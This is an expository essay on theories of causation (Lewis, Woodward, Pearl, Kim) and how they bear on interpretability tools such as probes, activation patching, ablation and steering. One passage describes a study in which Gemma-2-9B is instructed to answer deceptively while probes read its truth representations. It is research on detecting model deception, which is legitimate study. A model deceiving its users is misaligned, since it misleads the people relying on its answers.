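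Barker's slabs produce dependence without causation, and Elga's world raises the opposite problem. Suppose that the crash story did lead to the booking. If a world without the story could still match ours from half past nine that morning, she would still book the train that afternoon, and the booking would not depend on the story.

*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (Dunn 2011) defends Lewis by adding a criterion to the ranking of worlds by closeness. Dunn argues that closeness should depend on the laws of the special sciences as well as those of fundamental physics, and counts the Second Law of Thermodynamics, the law that entropy does not decrease, as a special-science law. A world in which slime unrots breaks that law on a huge scale, however few molecules a fundamental miracle has to move, so it is no longer a candidate for the closest world. Others have started afresh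 from physics. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann 2024) takes up Barry Loewer's analysis of counterfactuals, which builds on David Albert's work in statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of particles.

The importance of this dispute depends on what one wants from the theory. It is serious for Lewis, because he hoped to explain why causes come before their effects. Someone who wants to know about a train booking can assume that causes come first and stipulate that the past is held fixed.

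### Causation without dependence

An action can also have a cause it does not depend on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her fire, does not shoot. If she had not taken aim, the second would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on her taking aim, even though her taking aim was certainly one of its causes. Philosophers call this preemption, with the second assassin's act as the backup.

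Lewis introduced chains of dependence for cases like this one. Her bullet would not have been in flight if she had not taken aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by that time the second assassin has already given up. Two steps of dependence therefore lead from her taking aim to the death, and no such chain starts from the second assassin. The solution again needs the ban on backtracking. Otherwise one could argue that without the bullet she would not have fired, so the second assassin would have, and the death would not depend on her bullet.

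Internal states can have backups too. Lewis uses an example from Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. If she saw that he was going to do something else, she would take control of his nervous system and make him do what she wanted. She sees that he will do it anyway and leaves him alone. His behaviour would have been the same whatever the initial state of his brain, but his own brain state produced it. So the woman's anxiety may have caused her to book the train even if she would also have booked it when calm, perhaps because her sister, who hates flying, would have talked her into it.

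Chains of dependence do not cover every case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock is also on its way and would break the bottle anyway. The backup in the assassins' case dropped out early, but here nothing stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle until Suzy's has already broken it.

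Lewis's first remedy, quasi-dependence, compared Suzy's throw with an identical throw under the same laws but without Billy. In the second case, the shattering depends on the throw. Lewis reasoned that since the two sequences of events are alike in themselves, both must be causal if either is. He later called this a bad idea and gave five reasons. Two concern strange worlds, one where flying rocks make small random jumps and one where God plays a part in every causal relation. The other three come from more ordinary cases.

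In one of these, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" together, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer when orders conflict, advance because of the major. The sergeant's order may produce the same full sequence of events in their ears and brains as it would if he had shouted alone, so by the comparison it would also count as a cause. Lewis calls this trumping. The remaining reasons concern events that work by preventing a preventer. A fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber reaches its target. The bombing depends on the pilot's action, but only because of facts elsewhere, such as whether headquarters was about to recall the interceptor. No continuous series of events connects his action to the bombing, so there is no such series to compare with another case.

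Another remedy is to say that without Suzy's throw there would have been a different shattering, slightly later. But we don't normally think that a small delay makes something a different event. Lewis says he once postponed a talk from October to December because he wanted that same event to take place. L. A. Paul kept the insight but avoided this odd view of events by proposing that an effect depends on an event if, without that event, the effect would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Lewis went further and counted differences in how the effect occurs as well as when.

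Lewis's final theory defines causation in terms of influence. An event S influences an event A if whether, when or how A occurred would have varied across a substantial range of alterations of S. These alterations are versions of S that differ somewhat in timing or manner, perhaps including its complete absence. S causes A if a chain of influence runs from S to A. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whatever the sergeant was shouting. For internal states, this suggests that asking whether the woman would have booked without her anxiety is less useful than asking whether stronger fear would have made her book sooner, or whether a fear of tunnels would have made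 her take a coach.

Lewis's account still has problems. Almost everything has a little influence on almost everything else. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does Billy's rock. Lewis answers that influence comes in degrees and that we ignore the negligible ones, which seems fair, though it makes the line between a cause and a non-cause partly a matter of convention. Because causation runs along chains, he must also accept some odd results. If a dog bites off a bomber's right forefinger and the bomber therefore sets off his bomb with his left hand, Lewis concludes that the bite was a cause of the explosion. He sets aside cases of symmetrical overdetermination, such as two bullets that strike the heart together, because he thinks people have no clear opinion about them. He also admits that he has no good treatment of chance. If two terrorists plant unreliable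 bombs on two flights and only one explodes, the other bomb still made the headline "Airline bomb disaster" more likely, but did not cause it.

Appealing to influence does not remove the problem of epiphenomena either. Suppose a more vivid crash story makes the woman more frightened and, through her habit, quicker to book. Her fear and how quickly she books will then vary together across the whole range of stories. Her fear will therefore appear to influence her booking unless we hold the story fixed while varying the fear.

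Broadbent reverses the counterfactual, proposing that if S caused A, then S would not have occurred had A not occurred, and he defends the backtracking this requires. He offers the condition only as a necessary one, and argues that no counterfactual could be sufficient. The condition also could not show that S is idle. If U always produces both S and A, then on a backtracking reading, without the booking there would have been no story, and so no anxiety, even if the anxiety did not cause the booking.

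### What correlations can support

The woman has read a crash story, felt anxious and booked the train. Her friend says, "If you hadn't been anxious, you wouldn't have booked the train." The remark has two readings. For each, the 1,000-day example in the previous section gives the probability that she would have booked if she had been calm.

| What the reader of the remark does with the crash story | If the fork is right | If the chain is right |
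|---|---|---|
| Lets it vary, as calm days usually have no crash story | 18% | 18% |
| Keeps it as it was | 90% | 18% |

The first row is the backtracking reading. A diary of moods and tickets supports it well, but it is true under both diagrams, so it cannot help decide between them. The second row is the reading that bears on causation. The diary cannot support it, because the fork and the chain fit the diary equally well but give different answers. Someone who asserts the friend's sentence in its causal sense has therefore already assumed the chain and cannot offer the sentence as further evidence for it.

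It makes no difference if the woman says this herself, unless she has other evidence. She might remember mornings when she read about a crash, stayed calm and took her usual flight. Those memories would be some evidence, though whatever kept her calm may also have affected her choice of transport. If she has only noticed that she takes trains when she is nervous, that adds nothing to the evidence in the diary.

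The ambiguity is easier to miss with language models. "If this activation had been different, the answer would have been different" may be true simply because a different activation would have required a different prompt, which would have produced a different answer. On the causal reading, the activation changes while the prompt and weights stay the same. This never happens in the network's own computation, but a researcher can make it happen by overwriting the activation partway through a run.

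## Changing the internal state directly

Overwriting an activation is an intervention, a change made to a state from outside that affects other things only through that state. Several theories of causation start from this idea and say, roughly, that S causes A if changing S would be a way of changing A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a 1993 version by Peter Menzies and Huw Price that gives the central role to free action, and argues that free action is an inadequate basis. For example, someone could freely give the anxious woman a sedative that leaves her too drowsy to book, but this would affect the booking through her drowsiness as well as any change in her anxiety. Whether a change is an intervention depends on how it is connected to S and A, whoever or whatever brings it about.

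### Woodward's four conditions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) describes these connections without mentioning agents. Let I be whatever changes the state, such as a calming pill. I is an intervention on S with respect to A if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes a change in S. The pill has to make her calmer.
2. I takes over from the usual causes of S. With the pill, she is calm whether or not she has read a crash story.
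3. I affects A only through S, if at all. The pill must not also make her drowsy or give her a headache that puts her off flying.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of A that acts by a route avoiding S. She must not take the pill mainly on days without a crash story, because the story may affect her booking through habit.

Tossing a coin each morning to decide whether she takes the pill satisfies condition 4 but doesn't address drowsiness. A dummy pill helps with part of condition 3, since she might choose to fly just because she believes she has taken something for her nerves.

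On Woodward's account, S causes A if some possible intervention on S would change A, or its probability, in at least some circumstances. Critics object that this is circular, because the conditions for an intervention mention causes. Someone who lacked the idea of causation could not learn it from these conditions. But we can still use them as a test of whether her anxiety causes her bookings, because we don't need to know the answer to check them. They concern what the pill does and what else affects the booking.

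Woodward requires the crash story to stay in place, whereas Lewis hoped to derive this from his ranking of worlds. The drawback of Woodward's approach is that sometimes no change meets his conditions, most obviously if a state cannot vary independently of its physical basis.

### The do-operator

P(A | S) is the probability of a booking on days when we find her anxious. Judea Pearl writes P(A | do(S)) for the probability of a booking if we intervene to make her anxious. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states the rule for interventions as researchers apply it to neural networks. We replace whatever normally determines S with a constant and leave every other part of the system unchanged. In the diagram, this deletes all the arrows into S and keeps the arrows out of it.

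```
Fork:    S ← U → A    becomes    S     U → A
Chain:   U → S → A    becomes    U     S → A
```

In the formulas for the fork and the chain, the factor P(S | U) drops out, because S no longer depends on U:

```
Fork:    P(U, A | do(S))  =  P(U) × P(A | U)
Chain:   P(U, A | do(S))  =  P(U) × P(A | S)
```

In the 1,000-day example, suppose we make the woman anxious every day. She still reads a crash story on half of the days, so in the fork she books with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability is the same if we keep her calm every day. In the chain, she books with probability 0.82 if we make her anxious and 0.18 if we keep her calm. Unlike the diary of moods and tickets, this experiment distinguishes the fork from the chain.

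The test works only if the change is an intervention on S. Suppose a friend tries to calm her by hiding the newspaper. In the fork, the probability that she is anxious falls to 0.1, and so does the probability that she books. If he reads crash stories aloud to her instead, both rise to 0.9. Her bookings therefore change with her anxiety, even though her anxiety has no effect on them. The friend has violated condition 3 because he changed U, which affects A by a route that bypasses S.

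| | Fork (anxiety idle) | Chain (anxiety causes booking) |
|---|---|---|
| We observe that she is anxious / calm | 82% / 18% | 82% / 18% |
| We make her anxious / calm | 50% / 50% | 82% / 18% |
| We give her a crash story / hide it | 90% / 10% | 76% / 24% |

The faulty experiment produces a larger effect when the anxiety has no effect than when the story acts entirely through it, because in the chain some of the story's influence is lost on days when it fails to frighten her. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the experimenter changed the right thing. Instructing a language model to behave as if it were anxious has the same fault, because the instruction is part of the prompt.

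### Adjusting for the upstream cause

If nobody can change S directly, we can sometimes calculate what an intervention would do from observations alone. The method, known as adjustment, compares anxious and calm days separately for each value of U and then averages the results according to how common each value is overall:

```
P(A | do(S))  =  P(A | S, U) × P(U)  +  P(A | S, not-U) × P(not-U)
```

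This gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in the fork and 0.82 in the chain, as the real experiment would. The ordinary P(A | S) uses the same booking rates but gives days with a crash story a weight of 0.9, their share of her anxious days, so it counts the story's effect as the anxiety's.

Adjustment is most useful when both the story and her anxiety affect whether she books. Suppose she books with probability 0.9 after a story that frightens her, 0.6 after a story that leaves her calm, 0.4 when anxious without a story, and 0.1 when calm without one. Her diary would show bookings on 85% of anxious days and 15% of calm ones, a difference of 70 points. Adjusting for the story changes these figures to 65% and 35%, so making her anxious would raise the booking rate by only 30 points.

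The formula is correct only if U covers every common cause of S and A. It also goes wrong if we adjust for something that S affects. For example, if her anxiety makes her visit the railway's website, where she then books, comparing only days on which she visited the site hides the effect we are looking for. If the record of U is too coarse, as when a researcher does not separate vivid stories from brief ones, the resulting error remains in the adjusted estimate.

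Finally, every combination of S and U has to occur. A language model's whole prompt therefore cannot serve as U in the formula, because the activations cannot vary once the prompt is fixed. But networks are much easier to intervene on than people.

### Reading and changing the state of a network

A transformer computes in layers. For each piece of text, it keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the numbers already there. The list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. Many researchers think that networks represent concepts as such directions.

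To read a state, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe can score well merely by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give words random labels and see how well a probe learns those. Because a probe only measures the state, researchers have to change the state to find out what it does. There are three common ways to change it.

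Ablation means deleting a state by replacing an activation with something uninformative, such as zeros, its average value, or its value on an unrelated prompt. A researcher can also remove the direction that a probe has found and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with the phrases "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are". The researcher runs the model on the plural phrase and saves one component's activation. She then runs the model on the singular phrase, substitutes the saved activation at the same point, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If "are" becomes more likely relative to "is", the component affects the choice of verb.

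Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, averages the activations for images of one class, subtracts the average for another class, and adds the difference at every image position in a chosen layer. It then checks whether the model, given an image of the second class, writes a caption that fits the first.

Completely overwriting an activation satisfies Woodward's conditions 2 and 4, because the prompt no longer influences the activation and the researcher chooses the new value herself. She can also run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas the woman cannot repeat the same day. Steering is weaker in one respect, because it adds to the existing activation and so leaves the state partly dependent on the prompt.

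Condition 3 is the difficult one. McGrath and colleagues point out that we know a network's causal diagram with certainty, down to individual parameters, but that those parameters have no obvious meaning. The researcher therefore knows exactly which numbers she has changed, but is much less sure that they represent the singular subject, or the anxiety, and nothing else.

### Why a readable state need not be a used one

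A prompt affects both the activations and the output, so a probe can detect information about the prompt in the activations that correlates with the output even if no later step of the computation uses it. This is the same fork as in the diary example, with the probe in place of the diary.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense, where guessing would be right half of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on only past-tense pairs and 82.9% after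 training on ordinary pairs.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers representing words, learned in earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting values, the probe's accuracy for that type of network, trained on the full dataset, fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a property was useful for the task. It does not show that the networks ignored tense, since nobody removed the tense information to see what happened.

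In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a language model's internal state. They told the model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false, and used a linear probe to read from its activations whether a statement was true. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also top features in the other.

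They then deleted sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Deleting features high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. But deleting the features that mattered only to the probe moved the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. All the outputs were still "True" or "False", so the deletions had not simply broken the model.

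This comparison is skewed because the shared features were selected for their effect on the answer, so deleting them was likely to change answers. The gap also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Even 8.5% is well above the 1% for random features, which suggests that the probe's features have some influence on the answers. These results support the conclusion that a probe's reading can change a great deal while the behaviour changes little. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result for two smaller models, in which the features that produce a probe's score are largely different from those that drive the text.

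### Changes that reach the action by other routes

An experimenter who means to change one state may change several. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers used several methods to change or erase the model's representation of whether the subject was singular or plural, then applied separately trained probes to the altered activations.

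They scored each method on two scales from 0 to 1. Completeness measures how fully the targeted property changed, and selectivity measures how far the other property, here the number of the nearer noun, stayed as it was. They combined the two into a single score for reliability:

```
reliability  =  2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)
```

An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. Every method Canby and colleagues tested traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that erased the property did much worse than methods that replaced it with the opposite value, which is a reason to prefer replacement. The more reliable methods also changed the model's behaviour more, so the effects of good interventions were not just collateral damage. But Canby and colleagues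 checked only one other property, and a low score for damage to "keys" does not rule out damage to anything else.

Newer work on steering measures a wider range of effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how each steering direction, chosen to change one behaviour, affects 67 behaviours. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), stronger steering generally produced both more of the intended effect and more side effects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives a reason to expect these side effects. When a network packs many features into overlapping directions, adding to one feature inevitably changes others. If a researcher adds an "anxiety" direction and the model starts recommending trains, the cause may be an overlapping feature for caution or for Europe.

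*Does Steering Break Your Model?* also found that no steering method beat simple prompting in the trade-off between intended effects and side effects, in either of the two models tested. This is a good reason to use prompts to control a model, but not to test what S does, because a prompt changes U.

The same fault can spoil a test of a model's report about its internal state. If the altered activations change the report without acting through that state, this is called causal bypassing.

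### States that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce. Even averaging activations can do this. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, where the activations never lie.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small circuit to show how such a state can mislead. Four numbers, a to d, feed three units, and each unit outputs 0 unless its sum is positive:

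```
unit 1  =  max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
unit 2  =  max(0, b − 0.5)
unit 3  =  max(0, a + b − c − d)
score   =  unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3
```

A score above 0 means "yes". Only four states occur naturally, two for "yes" and two for "no". To turn "no" into "yes", a researcher averages each pair and adds the difference between the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the "no" states.

| State (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
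|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural "yes" (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural "yes" (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural "no" (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural "no" (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to "yes", but in one case the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. From that case, the researcher learns a way to make the circuit output "yes", but nothing about how it normally does so. If she moves the altered states to the nearest point between the two natural "yes" states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the score is 0 and the effect disappears.

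The example is artificial, but departures from natural states are common. Grant and colleagues examined three widely used methods in real networks, and all three produced activations further from the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain. They do not conclude that findings from these methods are wrong. Some departures are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others seem harmless in one context but change the answer in another, so testing a single context can miss them.

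One remedy is to search for interventions whose results resemble natural activations. The paper did this by adding a penalty for unnatural states when training the intervention. The penalty reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate, though the paper warns that it cannot rule out hidden routes. Another remedy is to flag unusual activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this for any activation unusually far from those in normal runs. It labels the departure harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect it might have had, and pernicious otherwise. The pernicious label is only a warning, since a large effect through an unusual state may still involve a route that the network normally uses.

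### When the rest of the network compensates

Compensation makes a cause look idle, whereas the faulty tests in the examples so far make an idle state look like a cause. Suppose that x normally copies an input u, and that the output is x plus a backup. The backup is 0 if x equals u, and otherwise it is u. Normally, all of the output comes from x. In this case of preemption inside a network, if we set x to 0, the backup supplies u instead and the output stays the same, so x looks idle.

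McGrath and colleagues adapted this example to explain what they had seen in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, with that component's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the score of the word that had originally scored highest.

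In their detailed examples, a later attention component contributed more, and components that normally lower the score of the favoured word lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so a component that contributed 10 points to the score might appear to contribute only 3. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. An earlier study had attributed similar behaviour to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

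Comparing the total and direct effects of a deletion can reveal whether later components compensate for it. The total effect includes everything those components do in response. The direct effect is measured with them held at their original values, so they cannot compensate. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. A small direct effect does little to show that a state is causally unimportant, because the state may act entirely through the later components that were held fixed.

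Mueller discusses a related case in which two components are each sufficient for the output. Deleting either one alone changes almost nothing, so a search that tests components one at a time may miss both. He recommends deleting components in combination, and also inserting a state into runs where it is normally absent to see whether the output appears. He concedes that nobody had yet found a clear case of two such components in a large language model, where the effects of several components usually add up. Inserting a state can also show only that it is able to produce the output, not that it did so on a particular occasion.

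Mueller's paper raises a further problem with small effects. A hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. His survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a state in a network can affect a second state that affects the output, without making any overall difference to the output. Mueller gives the example of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. An earlier search for components that affect the output had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that fed into it. When he looked for causes of that feature, he found a chain leading to it from features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

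Compensation may even be part of a network's normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly oppose the contribution of the one before. The earlier inputs that the two layers share might produce this correlation, so the researchers varied the earlier layer's contribution from nothing to double its usual strength while leaving everything before it unchanged. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, which is evidence that it responds to the earlier layer directly. When the researchers removed the earlier layer's contribution entirely, the next layer pushed in the same direction as the removed contribution, most strongly in the early layers.

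This makes it harder to avoid two errors at once. Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition weakens once the earlier contribution exceeds about twice its usual size. They suggest that this may be why other researchers have had to steer with up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. But a change that large is more likely to put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer does not oppose, but they have not yet tested this.

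## Conscious and other higher-level states, and the reports made about them

To find out whether anxiety makes the woman book a train, we have to change the anxiety and leave the other causes of the booking alone. A calming pill can change her anxiety while the crash story stays in place. But the pill works by changing the pattern of brain activity that makes her anxious, so it can't change the anxiety while her brain activity stays the same. Philosophers say that this pattern realises the anxiety, and that the anxiety supervenes on her brain activity, which means that the anxiety cannot change unless the brain activity changes too. Her brain activity can change without changing her anxiety, since many slightly different patterns would make her equally anxious.

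Beliefs, intentions and pains are higher-level states in this sense, and so is the temperature of a room, which depends on the motion of its molecules. The anxiety, S, depends in the same way on brain activity, B. B moves her fingers across the keyboard, so B is also a cause of A. The crash story caused A too and usually accompanied the anxiety, but on some days one occurred without the other, whereas S never changes without a change in B.

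### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that B leaves S with nothing to do. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, and Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, both take the argument from Kim's 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*. It has four premises:

1. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the movement of her fingers, that cause is B.
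2. Supervenience: S cannot change without a change in B.
3. Distinctness: S is not the same thing as B and does not reduce to it. The usual reason is that different patterns, perhaps in very different brains, can realise the same anxiety.
4. No systematic overdetermination: actions do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes, in the way that a man's death does if two bullets strike his heart together.

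Closure implies that B is enough to produce A. If S also caused A, then A would have two causes, because S and B are distinct, and so would every other action that a mental state produced. Since overdetermination on that scale is implausible, Kim concludes that S does not cause A. Supervenience makes it harder to accept two causes here than in the shooting. Each bullet travels along its own path, and someone could have stopped either one, but S has no path to A that is independent of B; in Kim's words, "there is only one causal process here".

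The argument is aimed at non-reductive physicalists, who believe that everything depends on the physical, but that mental states are distinct from physical ones and cause actions. Someone who denies that mental states are distinct avoids the argument, because if the anxiety just is B, it causes whatever B causes. Kim himself took this view of states that we can define by what they do. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, we can identify each instance of it with the brain state that plays that role. He thought that this fails for qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as the hurtfulness of pain, and concluded that qualia cannot be causes.

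Some critics reply that the argument proves too much. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, describes a shooting at close range. Whether the gun fires supervenes on the states of its particles, and those particles influence every particle in the victim's body. By Kim's reasoning, the particles would cause the death and the firing of the gun would not. Kim denied that his argument extends this far. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object instead to the idea that S must add something to the effect of B. Testing this would require comparing B with S to B without S, but supervenience makes B without S impossible.

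### Why Woodward's conditions make higher-level states idle

Shapiro and Sober hoped that Woodward's theory would rescue mental causes, since it requires only that some intervention on S would change A. Baumgartner shows that the theory, as Woodward first stated it, has the opposite result:

- An intervention on S must be independent of every cause of A that acts by a route avoiding S.
- B is a cause of A, and its route avoids S, because supervenience is not a causal relation.
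- Anything that changes S also changes B.
- So no intervention on S with respect to A is possible, and S does not cause A.

This argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. B has to be a cause of A, but not a sufficient one, and nobody has to rule out overdetermination. Baumgartner imagines a neuron that sets off two others, either of which is enough to fire a fourth. Woodward's theory can count both middle neurons as causes of the fourth neuron's firing, because a researcher could control each one separately. The theory excludes the anxiety as a cause because nobody can control it separately from B.

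In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner argues that whether mental states have physical effects is a question for science, and that a definition of causation should not answer it in advance. He therefore concludes that either the definition or the distinctness premise has to change, not that mental states have no physical effects.

One repair is to leave B out of the diagram and require an intervention to be independent only of the causes that remain. This allows the errors that Woodward's conditions were meant to prevent. If the diagram omitted the crash story, for example, a pill that she took mainly on days without a crash story would count as an intervention, and her anxiety would count as a cause of her bookings even though it had no effect on them. In 2008, Woodward considered a different answer, that a causal claim is ill-defined if the relevant intervention is impossible.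 That blocks the argument, but it makes the claim that anxiety causes bookings meaningless, and people who believe this claim want to say that it is true.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. His amended conditions, as Baumgartner reconstructs them in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, allow an intervention on S to change its base, B, and we do not hold B fixed when we look for a change in A. We must still hold the crash story fixed.

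Two medical examples support the exception. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one that promotes heart disease and one that prevents it. Nobody would test the effect of the total by varying it while holding both kinds fixed. Similarly, a researcher testing a drug does not try to give it without its chemical constituents. Baumgartner replies that total cholesterol is nothing more than the sum of the two amounts, and that the researcher assumes the drug works through its chemistry. Neither case involves a second cause that might confuse the results. But if S is distinct from B, as non-reductive physicalists insist, B could be such a cause.

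### A test that cannot fail

Under the amended conditions, whatever changes S is a common cause of S and B. Call it I. Two diagrams then fit every possible result:

```
S causes A:    I → S → A    and    I → B → A
S is idle:     I → S        and    I → B → A
```

Telling the diagrams apart would require changing S while holding B fixed, which is impossible because S supervenes on B. Yet the amended theory always supports the upper diagram, because A changes whenever an intervention changes S. Baumgartner objects that this assumes the answer, since someone who believes that the anxiety has no effect would predict the same results and has no reason to accept the definition.

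Woodward answers that the two diagrams describe the same situation. On his theory, a causal difference requires a difference in what interventions would do, so it is a mistake to ask which diagram is true. Baumgartner points out that this makes the arrow from S to A a drawing convention. A different convention, such as using as few arrows as possible, would always omit it. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), Woodward still denies that the base is a confounder. As Blanchard explains Woodward's view, a real common cause acts along separate routes, one of which can be blocked without affecting the other. We can jam a barometer without stopping the storm, but we cannot block the route from the pill to the anxiety without changing the route from the pill to B.

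Baumgartner seems right that no experiment favours the upper diagram over the lower one, though none favours the lower one either. We can still use the amended test to answer the question the crash story raised. If a pill that meets the amended conditions stops the woman from booking, then something about her being anxious, S or B, matters to the booking, and the story does not act only through her habit. If she still books, she would have done so whatever the relation between mind and brain.

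The exception for the base also causes errors. In one of Blanchard's examples, a court convicts a defendant only if all three judges vote to convict. The first judge becomes nervous whenever she votes to convict, and she never learns the verdict. The verdict supervenes on the three votes, so an intervention on it may change her vote, and when it does, her nervousness changes too. The amended theory therefore wrongly counts the verdict as a cause of her nervousness. A researcher could make the same mistake about an internal state with several parts. If only one part produces a report, changing the whole state will still change the report, and the researcher could conclude that the whole state caused it.

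Probabilities alone don't settle whether Kim is right. According to *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023), Alexander Gebharter argues that the theory combining causal diagrams with probabilities supports Kim. Once we know B, learning S gives us no more information about A, so B screens off S from A. But this screening off is trivial, because B already fixes S.

Gebharter and Maria Sekatskaya have since proposed loosening supervenience, so that a physical state makes a mental state highly probable without guaranteeing it. S could then vary while B stayed the same, so an intervention on S alone would at least be conceivable. They claim only that this makes mental causation possible. Anyone who also accepts closure should expect the intervention to have no effect on A, because if B is sufficient for A, A will follow from B whatever happens to S.

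### Which level makes the difference

In Kim's argument, the more detailed cause is the better candidate. List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, argue that whether it is better depends on the facts of the case. They define a cause as something that makes a difference. Their test resembles Lewis's causal dependence, in which A occurs if S does and does not occur if S does not, but they require both conditions to hold on nearby occasions as well as the actual one.

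Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon shows how counterfactual dependence can favour the more general cause. The pigeon pecks at all red things and nothing else, and someone shows it a scarlet triangle. Its pecking depends on the triangle being red rather than on the specific shade. If the triangle had not been red, the pigeon would not have pecked. If it had not been scarlet, it might well have been another shade of red, such as crimson, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

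Suppose that any of 40 patterns of brain activity would make the woman anxious, that each of them would lead her to book a train, and that no calm pattern would. Pattern 7 occurs. She would not have booked without the anxiety, but without pattern 7 one of the other 39 would probably have occurred and she would have booked anyway. The anxiety is therefore a better candidate for the cause than the pattern that realised it. But if pattern 7 alone led her to book, and the others left her too frightened to use the website, pattern 7 would make the difference rather than the anxiety, because she could easily have been anxious without booking.

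Difference-making also handles the three judges correctly, since the other two votes can change the verdict without affecting the first judge's nerves. But Blanchard rejects it as a requirement on causes. People sometimes survive being shot at close range, so firing a gun arguably fails the test even when it kills someone. The account also may not defeat the charge of idleness. The anxiety does better than pattern 7, but no better than the broader physical fact that one of the 40 patterns is present, because that fact holds exactly when she is anxious.

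### If experiences cause nothing, how can anyone report them?

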